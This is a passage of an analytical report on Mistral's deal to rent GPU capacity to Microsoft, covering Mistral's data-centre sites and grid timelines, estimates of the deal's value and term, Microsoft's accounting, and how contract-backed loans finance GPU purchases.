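Mistral could still find the remaining capacity by renting space in existing buildings, which is much quicker than constructing new ones. At Les Ulis, it planned to go from announcement to opening in about four months. Filling the 123 MW gap would take a dozen sites of that size, or a few larger ones, and Mistral would need to find landlords with that much spare power. EcoDataCenter could also build more at Borlänge. Mistral would need about 35,000 Vera Rubin GPUs to fill the extra space, at the middle estimate of 3.5 kW per GPU, so it would also have to order the equipment soon.

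Mistral is even further from its 2030 target of 1 GW. All four sites, with Fouju at its full 200 MW, total 277 MW, or 28 per cent of that target. Some of the rest may come from Campus AI, whose shareholders announced in 2026 that they would choose a second French site and aim for 3 GW nationwide. Gulf Today reported that the joint venture would give Mistral access to capacity "at scale across sites", but gave no figure for Mistral's share. Because the shareholders had not yet chosen the second site, it is very unlikely to help Mistral meet its 2027 target.

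### What could delay Fouju

A data centre of this size needs its own connection to the high-voltage grid, which can take longer to build than the data centre itself. RTE, which runs France's transmission network, signed a contract with Campus AI in January 2026. RTE (2026) promised 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, and will design the connection so that it can eventually carry 1,400 MW.

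Some dates reported in the press are earlier than the RTE contract allows. Euronews, citing French media, mentioned a campus with up to 1.4 GW before 2030, but under the contract the site would have half of that by the end of 2029.

Mistral's first 96 MW would take 40 per cent of the initial 240 MW, so it doesn't depend on the later stage. The full 200 MW might depend on that stage. If the 200 MW covers only the computing equipment, adding the 11 to 38 per cent that Vera Rubin sites need for cooling and other uses brings the total to between 222 and 276 MW, which could exceed the initial 240 MW. Campus AI may also have other tenants to supply.

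The more immediate problem is that RTE's deadline for the first stage of the connection is the end of 2027, and Mistral's capacity is due soon after, in early 2028. Engineers need power to test the racks before customers can use them, so if the connection were a few months late, Mistral's capacity would probably be about as late.

Fouju is also the first site to go through RTE's new "fast track" procedure, which the government announced at the AI summit in February 2025 and the energy regulator approved that spring. The procedure is open to a small number of sites that are well placed to receive a lot of power. It should help, but nobody has yet finished a project under it, so there is no record to judge the dates by.

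Nathalie Durand and François Gillard, the independent overseers of the public consultation, explain in *Bilan de la concertation* (2025) that RTE will first make a provisional grid connection and build the permanent substation later. This reduces the risk because the first buildings can open before all the electrical work is finished.

The consultation ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. Residents and local groups raised concerns about water and electricity use, the loss of farmland, and noise from cooling equipment and backup generators. Some called for a national moratorium on data centres. Others doubted that the project was commercially sound, partly because future operators had made no firm commitments. Mistral's 96 MW has since partly addressed that last concern, though Mistral is also a shareholder.

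Durand and Gillard had no power to approve or block the campus, but they asked Campus AI to explain how its timetable allowed for lawsuits and further questions from the environment authority. The developer also needed several permits, including an environmental authorisation and planning permission for the buildings. The grid connection was to go through a separate consultation. Any of these could delay the campus by months.

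Opposition continued into the summer of 2026. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June, describes a protest picnic of around 100 people. The regional environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary". A local environmental group was worried about pollution from the site's 613 backup generators and chemicals from its 680 cooling systems. The regional branch of the same environmental federation has also run a petition on GreenVoice, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, asking the mayor and the prefect (the state's local representative) to refuse the project.

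The mayor seems unlikely to agree. He told AFP that the village could take on sizeable projects with the millions of euros in tax it expected each year, compared with a current budget of €650,000. He also pointed out that the site is 2.8 km from the village. The national government also supports the project, through Bpifrance and the fast-track connection.

Local protest therefore looks more likely to delay the campus than to stop it. Turnout at meetings and picnics is a poor guide to how long any delay would last, because a single association with a good lawyer can challenge a permit in court. Eiffage, Campus AI and AFP's report all still gave 2028 as the date for the first phase, and there is no public sign of a revised date. But "early 2028" leaves very little time for a legal challenge or a late substation, so a date later that year wouldn't be surprising.

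### Which sites could serve Microsoft?

Since neither company has named a site, any answer is an inference from each site's date, power and hardware.

Bruyères-le-Châtel is the only site known to be running, so Microsoft could start there soonest. It would mostly get Blackwell GPUs (GB300s). If the estimate of 18,000 GPUs is right, the Blackwell GPUs already use about 41 of the site's 44 MW, which leaves room for fewer than 1,000 Vera Rubin GPUs at the middle estimate. Mistral bought the GB300s to train its own models and serve existing customers, so Microsoft would be competing with those uses for GPU time. The joint statement doesn't limit Microsoft to Vera Rubin GPUs, so it doesn't rule out using the GB300s.

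Les Ulis could hold between 2,300 and 4,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, depending on how much power each needs. The site is in France, which matches Dastin's report, and inference is a large part of what a cloud provider sells. But the third quarter of 2026 was early for Vera Rubin, so Mistral may have filled the site with Blackwell GPUs instead. Its 10 MW would also be little for Microsoft to share with Mistral's other customers.

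Borlänge's hardware best matches the July announcement. Mistral has already chosen Vera Rubin for the site, and the first 23 MW alone could power the "thousands" of GPUs. The main argument against Borlänge is Dastin's mention of France, but this is fairly weak if he was describing only the part of the deal that Azure customers will see, or if Mistral plans to use both countries.

Fouju is in France and has the most space. Its first 96 MW could hold between 22,000 and 38,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, so Microsoft could take a large block and still leave room for Mistral. But if the deal relies on Fouju, Microsoft committed in July 2026 to computing that it couldn't use for at least 18 months. Customers do sign that early for scarce capacity, but Microsoft said the deal would help it meet growing demand, which suggests it wants at least some of the GPUs sooner. Nvidia may also be selling a newer generation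 by 2028, which would give Mistral less reason to fill the site with Vera Rubin GPUs.

Most plausibly, Microsoft gets its first large block of Vera Rubin GPUs at Borlänge in 2027 and more at Fouju from 2028, perhaps with a small amount of existing capacity near Paris before that. A site that Mistral hasn't announced is a serious alternative. Mistral needs another 123 MW to have 200 MW running by the end of 2027, and a multibillion-dollar customer would be a good reason to lease it.

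## What is the deal worth, and how long does it run?

Microsoft and Mistral have not disclosed the value or length of the deal. "Multibillion" implies at least $2 billion, which would buy roughly 20 to 70 MW at the reported price of another Microsoft rental, depending on the length of the contract and the premium for newer chips. A value of $2 billion to $5 billion over about five years fits the other evidence best, though this estimate relies heavily on one comparable contract.

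### Nothing since July has narrowed the figure

Mensch wouldn't give Dastin specifics, but Mistral told AFP slightly more. According to *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), New Vision's longer version of AFP's report, the company said the deal gave it "greater visibility" for financing and developing Mistral Compute. In finance, "visibility" means predictable income. The term suggests payments over several years, but that could mean three years or ten.

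As of 11 September, just after Mistral raised €3 billion from investors, La Clé Publique still gave the deal's value only as "plusieurs milliards de dollars" (several billion dollars). No more precise figure appears to have come out by early December.

The silence is unsurprising because listed companies only have to disclose contracts that are material, meaning large enough to affect an investor's view of the company. A $5 billion contract over five years would cost Microsoft $1 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of its $331.8 billion revenue in the year to June 2026. The contract is certainly material for Mistral, but Mistral is privately owned and doesn't have to publish it.

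### Why the deal is hard to find in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft dated its latest annual report 29 July 2026, eight days after the announcement, but its figures stop at 30 June. The first balance sheet that could include the deal is therefore the one for 30 September. The annual report still shows how large Microsoft's totals are, which helps in judging whether a few billion dollars would be noticeable in them.

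Two of those totals could eventually include the Mistral deal. Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres. These leases run for 1 to 20 years, and the last will start in the 2033 financial year. Microsoft also had $194.1 billion of purchase commitments, which include take-or-pay contracts. It does not name any suppliers in its notes on these totals.

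Which total applies depends on whether Microsoft has its own block of GPUs or draws on a common pool, which the two companies left unclear in July. Broadly, accountants treat a contract as a lease if the customer controls particular equipment for the term, and as a service if the supplier decides which machines do the work. The contract is therefore probably a lease if Microsoft has its own block, and more likely a purchase commitment if it draws on a pool. The purchase commitment would cover only the amount that Microsoft must pay regardless of use.

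Microsoft seems to treat most of its large GPU rentals as leases rather than as purchase commitments. Only $25.1 billion of its purchase commitments fall due after June 2027. Its five-year, $19.4 billion contract with Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud (a company that mainly rents out GPUs), would probably take up more than half of that amount by itself, and Microsoft has several similar contracts.

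If the Mistral deal were a lease, it would make up 0.6 per cent of Microsoft's $329.1 billion lease total at $2 billion, or 1.5 per cent at $5 billion. The total was $92.7 billion a year earlier, so it rose by an average of about $4.5 billion a week. At that pace, the whole Mistral contract might equal a few days of new leases. As btw.media pointed out, Microsoft doesn't disclose the landlords, locations or power behind the total, or how much of it depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet.

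A purchase commitment would be easier to notice. A commitment of $2 billion to $5 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of the amount due after June 2027, so it could visibly raise the equivalent line in next year's report. Such a rise would be only weak evidence of the deal, because other purchases could also cause it.

The September quarter's capital spending doesn't help much in valuing the deal either. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, reported $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report on the results, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that some third-party computing would arrive in the second half instead. She probably meant the second half of Microsoft's financial year, January to June 2027.

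Hood's explanation is more evidence that Microsoft treats outside computing as leased equipment. Microsoft's capital spending includes finance leases, which work much like buying something on credit, so a late delivery lowers that spending. If Microsoft booked the rent as an ordinary running cost, a delay wouldn't affect capital spending. Mistral is unlikely to be one of the late suppliers, because its only announced Vera Rubin site isn't due until 2027.

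### How suppliers price computing

Small customers usually pay by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU used for one hour. A customer renting on demand can stop at any time and pays only for the hours it uses. A reserved GPU is cheaper per hour, but the customer normally pays for every hour of the term.

If a GPU costs $5 an hour on demand and $3 reserved, reserving it for a year (8,760 hours) costs $26,280, whether or not it is used. The same money would buy 5,256 hours on demand, so reserving is cheaper for anyone who needs the GPU more than 60 per cent of the time. A cloud company with a queue of customers easily needs it that much.

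Contracts involving thousands of GPUs are easier to price by the megawatt-year, which covers all the computing that one megawatt supports for a year. Analysts can also use this unit to compare contracts when they know the size of the site but not the number of GPUs. At the earlier estimate of 2.3 kW per GB300, one megawatt runs about 435 GPUs, so $10 million per megawatt-year works out to about $2.60 per GPU-hour.

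Some customers pay part of the price in advance. The supplier then needs to borrow less and can offer a discount, but the customer may lose money if the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering. Two contracts with the same headline value can therefore have quite different real prices.

Customers normally start paying for computing capacity when the supplier hands it over in working order, which can be long after they sign the contract. If the capacity arrives in stages, each stage can have its own start and end date. A five-year contract signed in July 2026 could therefore run until 2032 for GPUs delivered at Borlänge in 2027, and until 2033 for GPUs delivered at Fouju in 2028.

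### Microsoft's other rentals

Microsoft rents GPUs from at least four other specialist suppliers. The table gives the main reported terms. A dash means no confirmed figure.

| Supplier | Value | Term | Capacity | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | $19.4 billion | 5 years | – | New Jersey |
| IREN | $9.7 billion (press figure) | 5 years (press figure) | About 200 MW (press figure) | Texas |
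| Nscale | – | – | About 200,000 GB300s, including 104,000 in Texas | Texas, Portugal and other sites |
| Lambda | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | "Multibillion" | – | Part of an expansion by "thousands" of GPUs | Europe |

The Nebius value comes from *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is best treated as an upper figure, because headline totals for such contracts sometimes include optional extra capacity. Stanciuc also wrote, citing Bloomberg, that Lambda had borrowed about $1 billion to buy GPUs that Microsoft will lease. Microsoft's rent is probably higher than the loan, since Lambda has to repay the lender, run the machines and make a profit.

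The known values come from Nebius and IREN, listed companies whose shareholders need to know about contracts this large, while Lambda is still private, like Mistral. Mistral's secrecy is therefore weak evidence that its deal is unusually small or has unusual terms.

In both cases where a term has been reported, it is five years. That length also suits the equipment, since GPUs lose much of their value within a few years as newer ones come out. Microsoft's finance leases have 13 years left on average, but they are a poor guide because many are for buildings, which outlast several generations of chips. For the Mistral deal, five years is the best single guess, and three to seven years is a reasonable range.

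### An estimate from the price per megawatt

Of these contracts, only IREN's has a reported value, term and size in megawatts. It is worth $9.7 billion over five years, or $1.94 billion a year, which is $9.7 million a year for each of its 200 megawatts.

If Microsoft pays Mistral the same amount each year for five years, a $2 billion commitment comes to $400 million a year and buys about 41 MW. A $5 billion commitment comes to $1 billion a year and buys about 103 MW. The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the results are estimates.

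| Assumption | $2 billion buys | $5 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| IREN's rate, five years | 41 MW | 103 MW |
| Three years | 69 MW | 172 MW |
| Seven years | 29 MW | 74 MW |
| Vera Rubin costs 50% more per megawatt | 27 MW | 69 MW |
| Vera Rubin costs twice as much per megawatt | 21 MW | 52 MW |
| Electricity costs €50 more per megawatt-hour | 39 MW | 98 MW |
| IREN's 200 MW excludes cooling and other site power | 46 to 57 MW | 114 to 142 MW |

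The same total spread over more years pays for less capacity each year. But a supplier with a three-year contract has less time to recover the cost of its GPUs, so it would ask for a higher annual rate. The actual difference in capacity between a three-year and a seven-year term is therefore smaller than in the table.

The premium for newer chips is harder to judge. Vera Rubin's peak performance per watt is up to twice that of GB300, and if prices rose by the same factor, the rate would be about $19.4 million per megawatt-year. Microsoft could probably negotiate a lower rate, since it can also buy Vera Rubin GPUs directly from Nvidia. But component prices have risen, and on its July earnings call Microsoft (2026) cited the increase as one reason for its $41 billion of capital spending in the June quarter. A premium of around 50 per cent is a reasonable middle assumption, but there is no published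 Vera Rubin contract to check it against.

Even expensive European electricity would be a minor part of the price, because the GPUs cost so much. One megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. If Mistral paid €50 more per megawatt-hour than IREN, a large difference, the extra cost would be €438,000, or about $500,000 at the July exchange rate, which is 5 per cent of the annual rate. Microsoft may also have to pay for electricity separately under the contract, in which case the headline value might not include it.

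Some companies count all the power a site can use, while others count only the power for the computing equipment. The last line of the table covers the possibility that IREN's 200 MW is only for computing equipment. In that case, the whole site would need 222 to 276 MW, using the 11 to 38 per cent allowance for Vera Rubin sites, and the price per megawatt of total site power would be only $7.0 million to $8.7 million a year.

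### Does the estimate fit the other evidence?

The number of GPUs provides a rough check. At IREN's rate, $2 billion buys 41 MW, which could power about 11,800 Vera Rubin GPUs at the middle estimate of 3.5 kW each. At double that rate, $2 billion buys enough capacity for about 5,900. The word "thousands" fits 5,900 well but 11,800 only loosely. These figures cover only Microsoft's part of the capacity, so Mistral's whole expansion must be larger.

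A $5 billion contract fits the companies' description of "thousands" of GPUs less well, because it would pay for between 14,700 and 29,500, which they would more naturally have called "tens of thousands". If the contract runs for five years and covers only the new GPUs, its value is therefore more likely to be at the lower end of the $2 billion to $5 billion range. It could still be higher if the contract lasts longer, includes some of Mistral's existing Blackwell GPUs, or covers later deliveries that the companies didn't count in "thousands".

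The first 23 MW at Mistral's Borlänge site would bring in $1.1 billion over five years at IREN's rate and $2.2 billion at double that rate. Borlänge could support a multibillion-dollar contract on its own only if Microsoft took nearly all of that capacity at close to the higher rate. More likely, the deal also covers Fouju or a site that Mistral hasn't announced.

Mistral's capacity also limits how much the deal can be worth. The company has secured 173 MW, counting Fouju's first 96 MW. Renting out all of it for five years would bring in $8.4 billion at IREN's rate and $16.8 billion at double that rate. Microsoft is taking only part of this capacity, and Mistral needs computing for its own models and its other customers. A contract as large as Nebius's would require Mistral to find a lot more capacity.

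The price is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from press figures for one contract, in another country and for an older generation of GPUs. A second contract with a known value and power would improve the estimate more than refining the arithmetic would. The Nebius contract can't serve as that second contract until its power is confirmed. At IREN's rate, it would cover 400 MW.

### Why Microsoft rents as well as builds

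The most obvious reason for the deal is that Microsoft can't meet its customers' demand. Hood told investors in July that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment", and cited spot prices for computing as a sign of the shortage. When Microsoft's engineers found extra capacity during the quarter, Azure sold it almost immediately. She was still describing a shortage in October, 凤凰网 reported, when Azure's quarterly revenue was up 48 per cent from a year earlier.

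Mistral will contribute little to solving that problem. Microsoft said in July that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in a single quarter and was on track to roughly double its total in two years. A gigawatt a quarter is about 11 MW a day, so Microsoft would add the 41 MW in the basic estimate in less than four days. In his prepared remarks to investors eight days after the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, talked about Mistral's models but didn't mention renting its GPUs.

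The global average hides local shortages, however, and a gigawatt added mostly elsewhere doesn't help a customer who needs computing in France. Mistral has already arranged buildings and grid connections in Europe, so Microsoft can use them without starting its own projects. Renting from a European company may also appeal to customers who worry about American control of their computing.

Renting capacity saves Microsoft time mainly when the supplier has power and buildings that Microsoft lacks. Microsoft has less control over an outside supplier's schedule, as the late deliveries in the September quarter showed. It has also become faster at installing GPUs itself. Nadella said that in its largest regions, the company had nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use.

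Money is a less convincing explanation, because Microsoft's operations brought in $182.9 billion of cash in the year to June and it could easily have bought a few thousand more GPUs. Stanciuc did write that Microsoft's contract with Lambda gives it computing without the debt, and the same would apply to the Mistral deal unless Microsoft pays in advance.

Spreading the payments has some value. In the June quarter, Microsoft had $19.6 billion left from $55.4 billion of operating cash after paying for property and equipment, and Hood has promised investors that the remainder will stay positive over the current financial year. Spreading payments across hundreds of billions of dollars of leases makes a big difference to whether Microsoft can keep that promise, though any one rental makes little difference.

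In July Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital spending for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, from an earlier forecast that btw.media puts at roughly $190 billion, without cutting its plans. It now assumes that its buildings will last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases, which capital spending excludes. Renting GPUs doesn't necessarily make Microsoft's capital spending look smaller, because a rental could still count if it is a finance lease.

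### Who is left with the old GPUs?

Mistral owns the GPUs, but renting them protects Microsoft from their loss of value only after the contract ends. Suppose the GPUs are useful for six years and Microsoft rents them for five at a fixed price. If Nvidia releases a chip twice as good in the second year, Microsoft must keep paying the old price for the remaining three or more years while its competitors use the newer chips. Mistral loses only if the GPUs bring in less in the sixth year than it expected.

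A three-year contract would leave Mistral with more of the risk. When it ended, Mistral would have to find another customer for GPUs already halfway through their useful life, perhaps at a much lower price. The undisclosed term therefore matters almost as much as the undisclosed value, because it determines which company pays if the chips age quickly.

Renting could even leave Microsoft less flexible than buying. When an analyst on the July call asked how the company would protect itself if the industry built too much, Hood replied that most of its spending now goes on GPUs and CPUs, which it can order at relatively short notice, so it would "just slow down" if demand fell. Under a take-or-pay contract with Mistral, Microsoft couldn't do that, because it would owe the money whether or not its customers still wanted the computing.

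The commercial contracts that Microsoft has signed with customers but not yet fulfilled last about 2.3 years on average, so a five-year rental would outlast many of them. Microsoft would then have to renew the contracts or find other uses for the GPUs. It is better placed than most companies to find other uses, because its own products, such as Copilot, also need computing capacity.

By renting, Microsoft avoids more of the risk on the buildings. If it built its own data centre near Paris, it would own a building it expects to use for 25 years. It can leave a rented one after perhaps five years, and Mistral and its landlords then have to find another tenant.

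## How does a customer's commitment help finance a data centre?

A data-centre company can borrow much of the cost of its GPUs if a reliable customer has already promised to rent them, because lenders can then count on the customer's payments. In the example below, the company can borrow about two thirds of the cost of the equipment with a five-year contract, but less than half with a three-year contract. The rest has to come from shareholders, or from the customer if it pays in advance.

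### Why GPUs are hard to borrow against

A company that rents out GPUs has to order, install and test them before it can charge customers. Young companies rarely have enough cash for that, and banks see them as risky because they have little or no record of profit. Even CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has a "junk" rating from all three main rating agencies, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026).

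The GPUs aren't very good security either, because they lose value quickly. A customer's contract gives lenders something steadier to lend against. Banks have financed power plants this way for decades, relying on a utility's promise to buy the electricity, as Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) points out.

Some young companies do borrow on their general credit. Nscale, then two years old, arranged a $900 million credit line with 12 banks in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) compared it to a corporate overdraft in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*. But Nscale had raised $2 billion from shareholders four months earlier, and until then it had mostly borrowed project by project.

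### How a contract-backed loan works

The data-centre company first sets up a separate subsidiary to borrow the money and own the GPUs. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the American securities regulator, describes this arrangement for an $8.5 billion loan signed in March 2026. The borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and the loan mainly pays for the equipment needed to serve one customer contract. If the subsidiary can't repay, the lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself only for specified "bad acts", a term that usually covers misconduct such as fraud. Bankers call this limited recourse, and Linklaters used the same term for the banks' loan to Mistral.

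The customer then pays its fees to the subsidiary. Lenders strongly prefer take-or-pay contracts, because otherwise they would have to predict how much computing the customer will want in four years.

The lenders get a claim on almost everything the subsidiary owns, including the GPUs and the customer's payments. In the CoreWeave loan, they also have a claim on the shares in the subsidiary. The claim on the shares could be more useful than the claim on the GPUs, because the lenders could take over a working business with a paying customer instead of selling used servers.

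The borrower usually takes the money in stages, an arrangement called a delayed draw. CoreWeave can draw on its $8.5 billion until June 2027 and pays 0.5 per cent a year on whatever it hasn't yet drawn. Voltgrid's figures show about $4.6 billion outstanding at the end of September, six months after signing.

Lenders don't always pay out early enough to solve the original problem, though. Global Data Center Hub reports that Lambda, another American neocloud, can draw on its October 2026 loan only as each cluster of GPUs goes into service. Until then, Lambda must pay for the GPUs another way. Nebius borrowed even later in the process, raising money in July against GPUs that a customer was already using. Nebius (2026) said it would spend the money on capacity for other customers, so the first contract helps to finance the next data centre.

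Once the GPUs are running, the customer's fees cover operating costs first, then loan interest and repayments. The owner keeps what is left. Lenders want the income after operating costs to exceed the loan payments by a comfortable margin, which they measure with the debt-service coverage ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means $1.50 of available cash for every $1 due.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example don't describe Mistral or any other real company. Suppose a company needs $600 million of equipment, and a customer agrees to pay $200 million a year for five years. Electricity, rent and staff cost $50 million a year, leaving $150 million. If lenders require that amount to be at least 1.5 times the company's annual interest and repayments, the company can spend up to $100 million a year on them.

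At 7 per cent interest, five annual payments of $100 million repay a loan of about $410 million:

$100 million × (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) ÷ 0.07 = $410 million

The payments total $500 million, so interest accounts for the other $90 million. The company still needs $190 million for the equipment.

If shareholders provide that $190 million, they get back the $50 million a year left after the loan payments, or $250 million over five years. That is a return of about 10 per cent a year before tax, plus whatever the GPUs earn after the contract ends. Shareholders also take the first losses. If running costs doubled to $100 million a year, the company could still just make its loan payments, but shareholders would get nothing.

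With a three-year contract at the same annual fee, the loan falls to about $262 million and the company needs $338 million from elsewhere. After running costs, the customer's fees come to only $450 million over the three years, which doesn't cover the cost of the equipment. Shareholders would get back $150 million by the end of the contract and would depend on a second customer for the rest. A second customer that used the GPUs for two more years would have to pay at least $144 million a year, 28 per cent less than the original fee, for shareholders to recover their money.

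A higher fee could make up for the shorter contract. To support the original $410 million loan over three years, the customer would have to pay about $284 million a year, 42 per cent more.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loan | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract, 7% interest, 1.5 times cover | $410 million | $190 million |
| Three-year contract | $262 million | $338 million |
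| 9.8% interest | $381 million | $219 million |
| 1.35 times cover | $456 million | $144 million |
| 1.15 times cover | $535 million | $65 million |

The interest rate affects the size of the loan much less than the length of the contract does. Raising the rate by almost three percentage points reduces the loan by 7 per cent, while cutting two years from the contract reduces it by 36 per cent. Within the ranges used here, the amount of cover also matters more than the rate.

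### What a prepayment adds

A customer can reduce the $190 million gap by paying some of its fees in advance, but the gap usually falls by less than the prepayment. Suppose the customer pays $100 million at signing and the supplier deducts $20 million from each of the five annual bills. The supplier then has $130 million a year after running costs instead of $150 million, so it can borrow only $355 million. The loan and the prepayment together provide $455 million, which reduces the gap shareholders must cover by $45 million, to $145 million.

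Prepayment is most useful because it arrives early. The company can use the money to order GPUs straight away, while lenders may not lend until the machines are running.

Prepayments can be very large. Circlo, a little-known website, reported that prepayments from Meta and Microsoft would cover about 60 per cent of Nebius's expansion costs, and that shares and debt would cover the rest. In the example, a 60 per cent prepayment would be $360 million. Even with the smaller loan that the reduced fees could support, only another $27 million would be needed. The Nebius figure is best treated as approximate, but it suggests that a big customer can sometimes finance more of the equipment than banks do.

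### What a creditworthy customer changes

Two CoreWeave loans show how much lenders care about who is paying. The $8.5 billion loan relies on a contract with a single customer, which Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identifies as Meta. Seven weeks later CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two large customers whose credit was below investment grade, the range of ratings for relatively safe debt. Friedman notes in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the two loans had the same lead banks and basic structure.

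The rating agency Moody's rated the Meta loan A3, the fourth-lowest investment-grade rating, and the other loan Ba2, five steps below A3. Floating-rate GPU loans usually charge a margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars. CoreWeave pays a margin of 2.25 percentage points on the floating part of the Meta loan and 4.50 points on the other loan, a difference of $22.5 million a year on $1 billion of debt.

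Lenders also asked for less protection on the Meta loan. CoreWeave has to keep the coverage ratio at 1.15 or above once the drawing period ends, compared with 1.35 for the $3.1 billion loan. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the parent company had to guarantee the $3.1 billion loan in full. Lenders normally leave some room above these minimum ratios when deciding how much to lend, so the loans in the last two rows of the example table are upper limits. But they suggest that a creditworthy customer helps a supplier borrow more, as well as more cheaply.

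The next table gives the terms of six loans from 2026. Each loan gives the lenders a claim on GPU equipment and the related customer payments. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Borrower and month | Size | Interest | Final repayment | Ratings | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points (floating part) | March 2032 | A3, A (low) | One investment-grade customer |
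| CoreWeave, May | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.50 points | November 2031 | Ba2, BB+ | Two below investment grade |
| Nebius, July | About $775 million | SOFR + 2.50 points | October 2030 | – | One investment-grade customer |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50 points | September 2031 | Ba2, BB+ | Several, in AI, finance and technology |
| Lambda, August | $926 million | SOFR + 3.00 points | December 2030 | Baa2 | One investment-grade customer |
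| Lambda, October | $1.008 billion | 6.78% fixed | – | Baa1, A (low) | Two investment-grade customers |

The example's 7 per cent is realistic for a supplier with a strong customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, put the total rate on the Nebius loan at roughly 6.8 per cent, which implies a SOFR of about 4.3 per cent. With SOFR at that level, CoreWeave would pay about 9.8 per cent on its August loan, the higher rate in the example table.

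Nebius also said that its loan and the customer's cash together cover more than 100 per cent of the cost of installing the GPUs. The bank loan alone may not have covered the full cost. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because any profitable contract should eventually bring in more than the equipment cost.

Microsoft is probably one of the two customers behind Lambda's October loan. The loan is almost the same size as the debt that Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, linked to Microsoft in late August. That debt came from private investors, and Lambda marketed the October loan to insurers, who often buy private debt. Lambda also said the October loan took it into its third new credit market in 18 months, which is consistent with the deal reported in August closing in October. But Bloomberg's sources didn't mention a second customer, so these could be separate loans.

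If it is the same loan, it is the closest available guide to how lenders value a promise from Microsoft to rent GPUs from a young company. They rated the loan well within investment grade and accepted interest of less than 7 per cent, though Lambda's other customer may have helped it get those terms.

### Late delivery

A take-or-pay contract protects the supplier only if it delivers the capacity. If the GPUs are late, the customer may have the right to delay payment or cancel. The lenders would then have a claim on equipment that no one is paying to use.

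A delay can hurt the company even if the customer stays. Suppose the company in the example has drawn its whole $410 million loan and the site opens six months late. It owes about $14 million of extra interest. If the contract still ends on the original date, the company also loses $100 million in fees and has only four and a half years to repay the loan. Its coverage ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.3, below the 1.35 minimum in some of CoreWeave's loans. Some contracts do have fixed end dates. Meta's September 2025 commitment to CoreWeave runs to 14 December 2031, according to Voltgrid.

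Lenders can avoid most of this risk by withholding the money until the GPUs are working, as they did with Lambda in October. The Nebius loan avoids it too, because the customer was already using the equipment. But waiting leaves the risk with the supplier, which has already ordered the GPUs and may have to pay for them without the loan.

CoreWeave can draw loan funds earlier, so its lenders need other protection. Under the $8.5 billion loan, certain "adverse events" affecting important contracts count as a default. A default typically lets lenders demand repayment before the borrower runs out of cash. If a customer is lost, though, the lenders may still have to find someone else to rent the GPUs.

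### Debt that outlasts the contract

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave (2026) said its earlier loans of this kind were backed by contracts that lasted at least as long as the debt. When the current contracts end, it can renew them or find new customers, subject to conditions in the loan agreement.

Under the same arrangement, the company in the example would borrow $410 million over five years against a three-year contract, and would still owe the lenders $181 million when the contract ended. The GPUs would then have to bring in $150 million a year to cover running costs and loan payments, so rents could fall by 25 per cent before the company was unable to meet them. If the company had to keep cover at 1.35 times, rents could fall by only 7.5 per cent.

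It's hard to say whether a fall of that size is likely. Nvidia could release one or two new generations of GPUs within three years, but if the current shortage lasted, older ones could still rent for close to their original price.

The loan's price suggests that lenders were less confident in the long-term value of GPUs than CoreWeave said the loan showed. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), banks first offered the loan to investors at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over SOFR, but raised that to 5.5. They also discussed selling it at 97 cents on the dollar instead of 99. At 97 cents, CoreWeave would receive $78 million less than it has to repay.

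The August loan costs one percentage point more than the $3.1 billion loan from May, although both have the same ratings, the same minimum cover and a guarantee from CoreWeave. Some of the difference is probably because the August loan relies on contract renewals. Some may reflect a more nervous market, since The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (2026) reported that loan investors had started to push back in August.

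Lambda took a safer approach in August. Lambda (2026) said it will repay its $926 million loan in full by the end of 2030, on a schedule that matches the customer's payments, so it won't have a large final payment to refinance. Investors offered almost $2 billion for the loan, The Next Web reported, and Lambda paid 3 percentage points over SOFR, after the banks had initially suggested as much as 3.75. Days earlier, CoreWeave's margin had risen during its own debt sale. Investors were still willing to lend against GPUs, but they charged much more when repayment depended on a customer who hadn't signed yet.

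Full repayment also makes the resale value of the GPUs less important. In the original five-year example, the debt falls to $262 million after two years, or 44 per cent of what the equipment cost, and to 30 per cent after three. If the customer stopped paying, the lenders would recover their money only if the used GPUs sold for enough to cover the remaining debt. The Next Web noted that no one in the industry has yet had to test assumptions about resale values.

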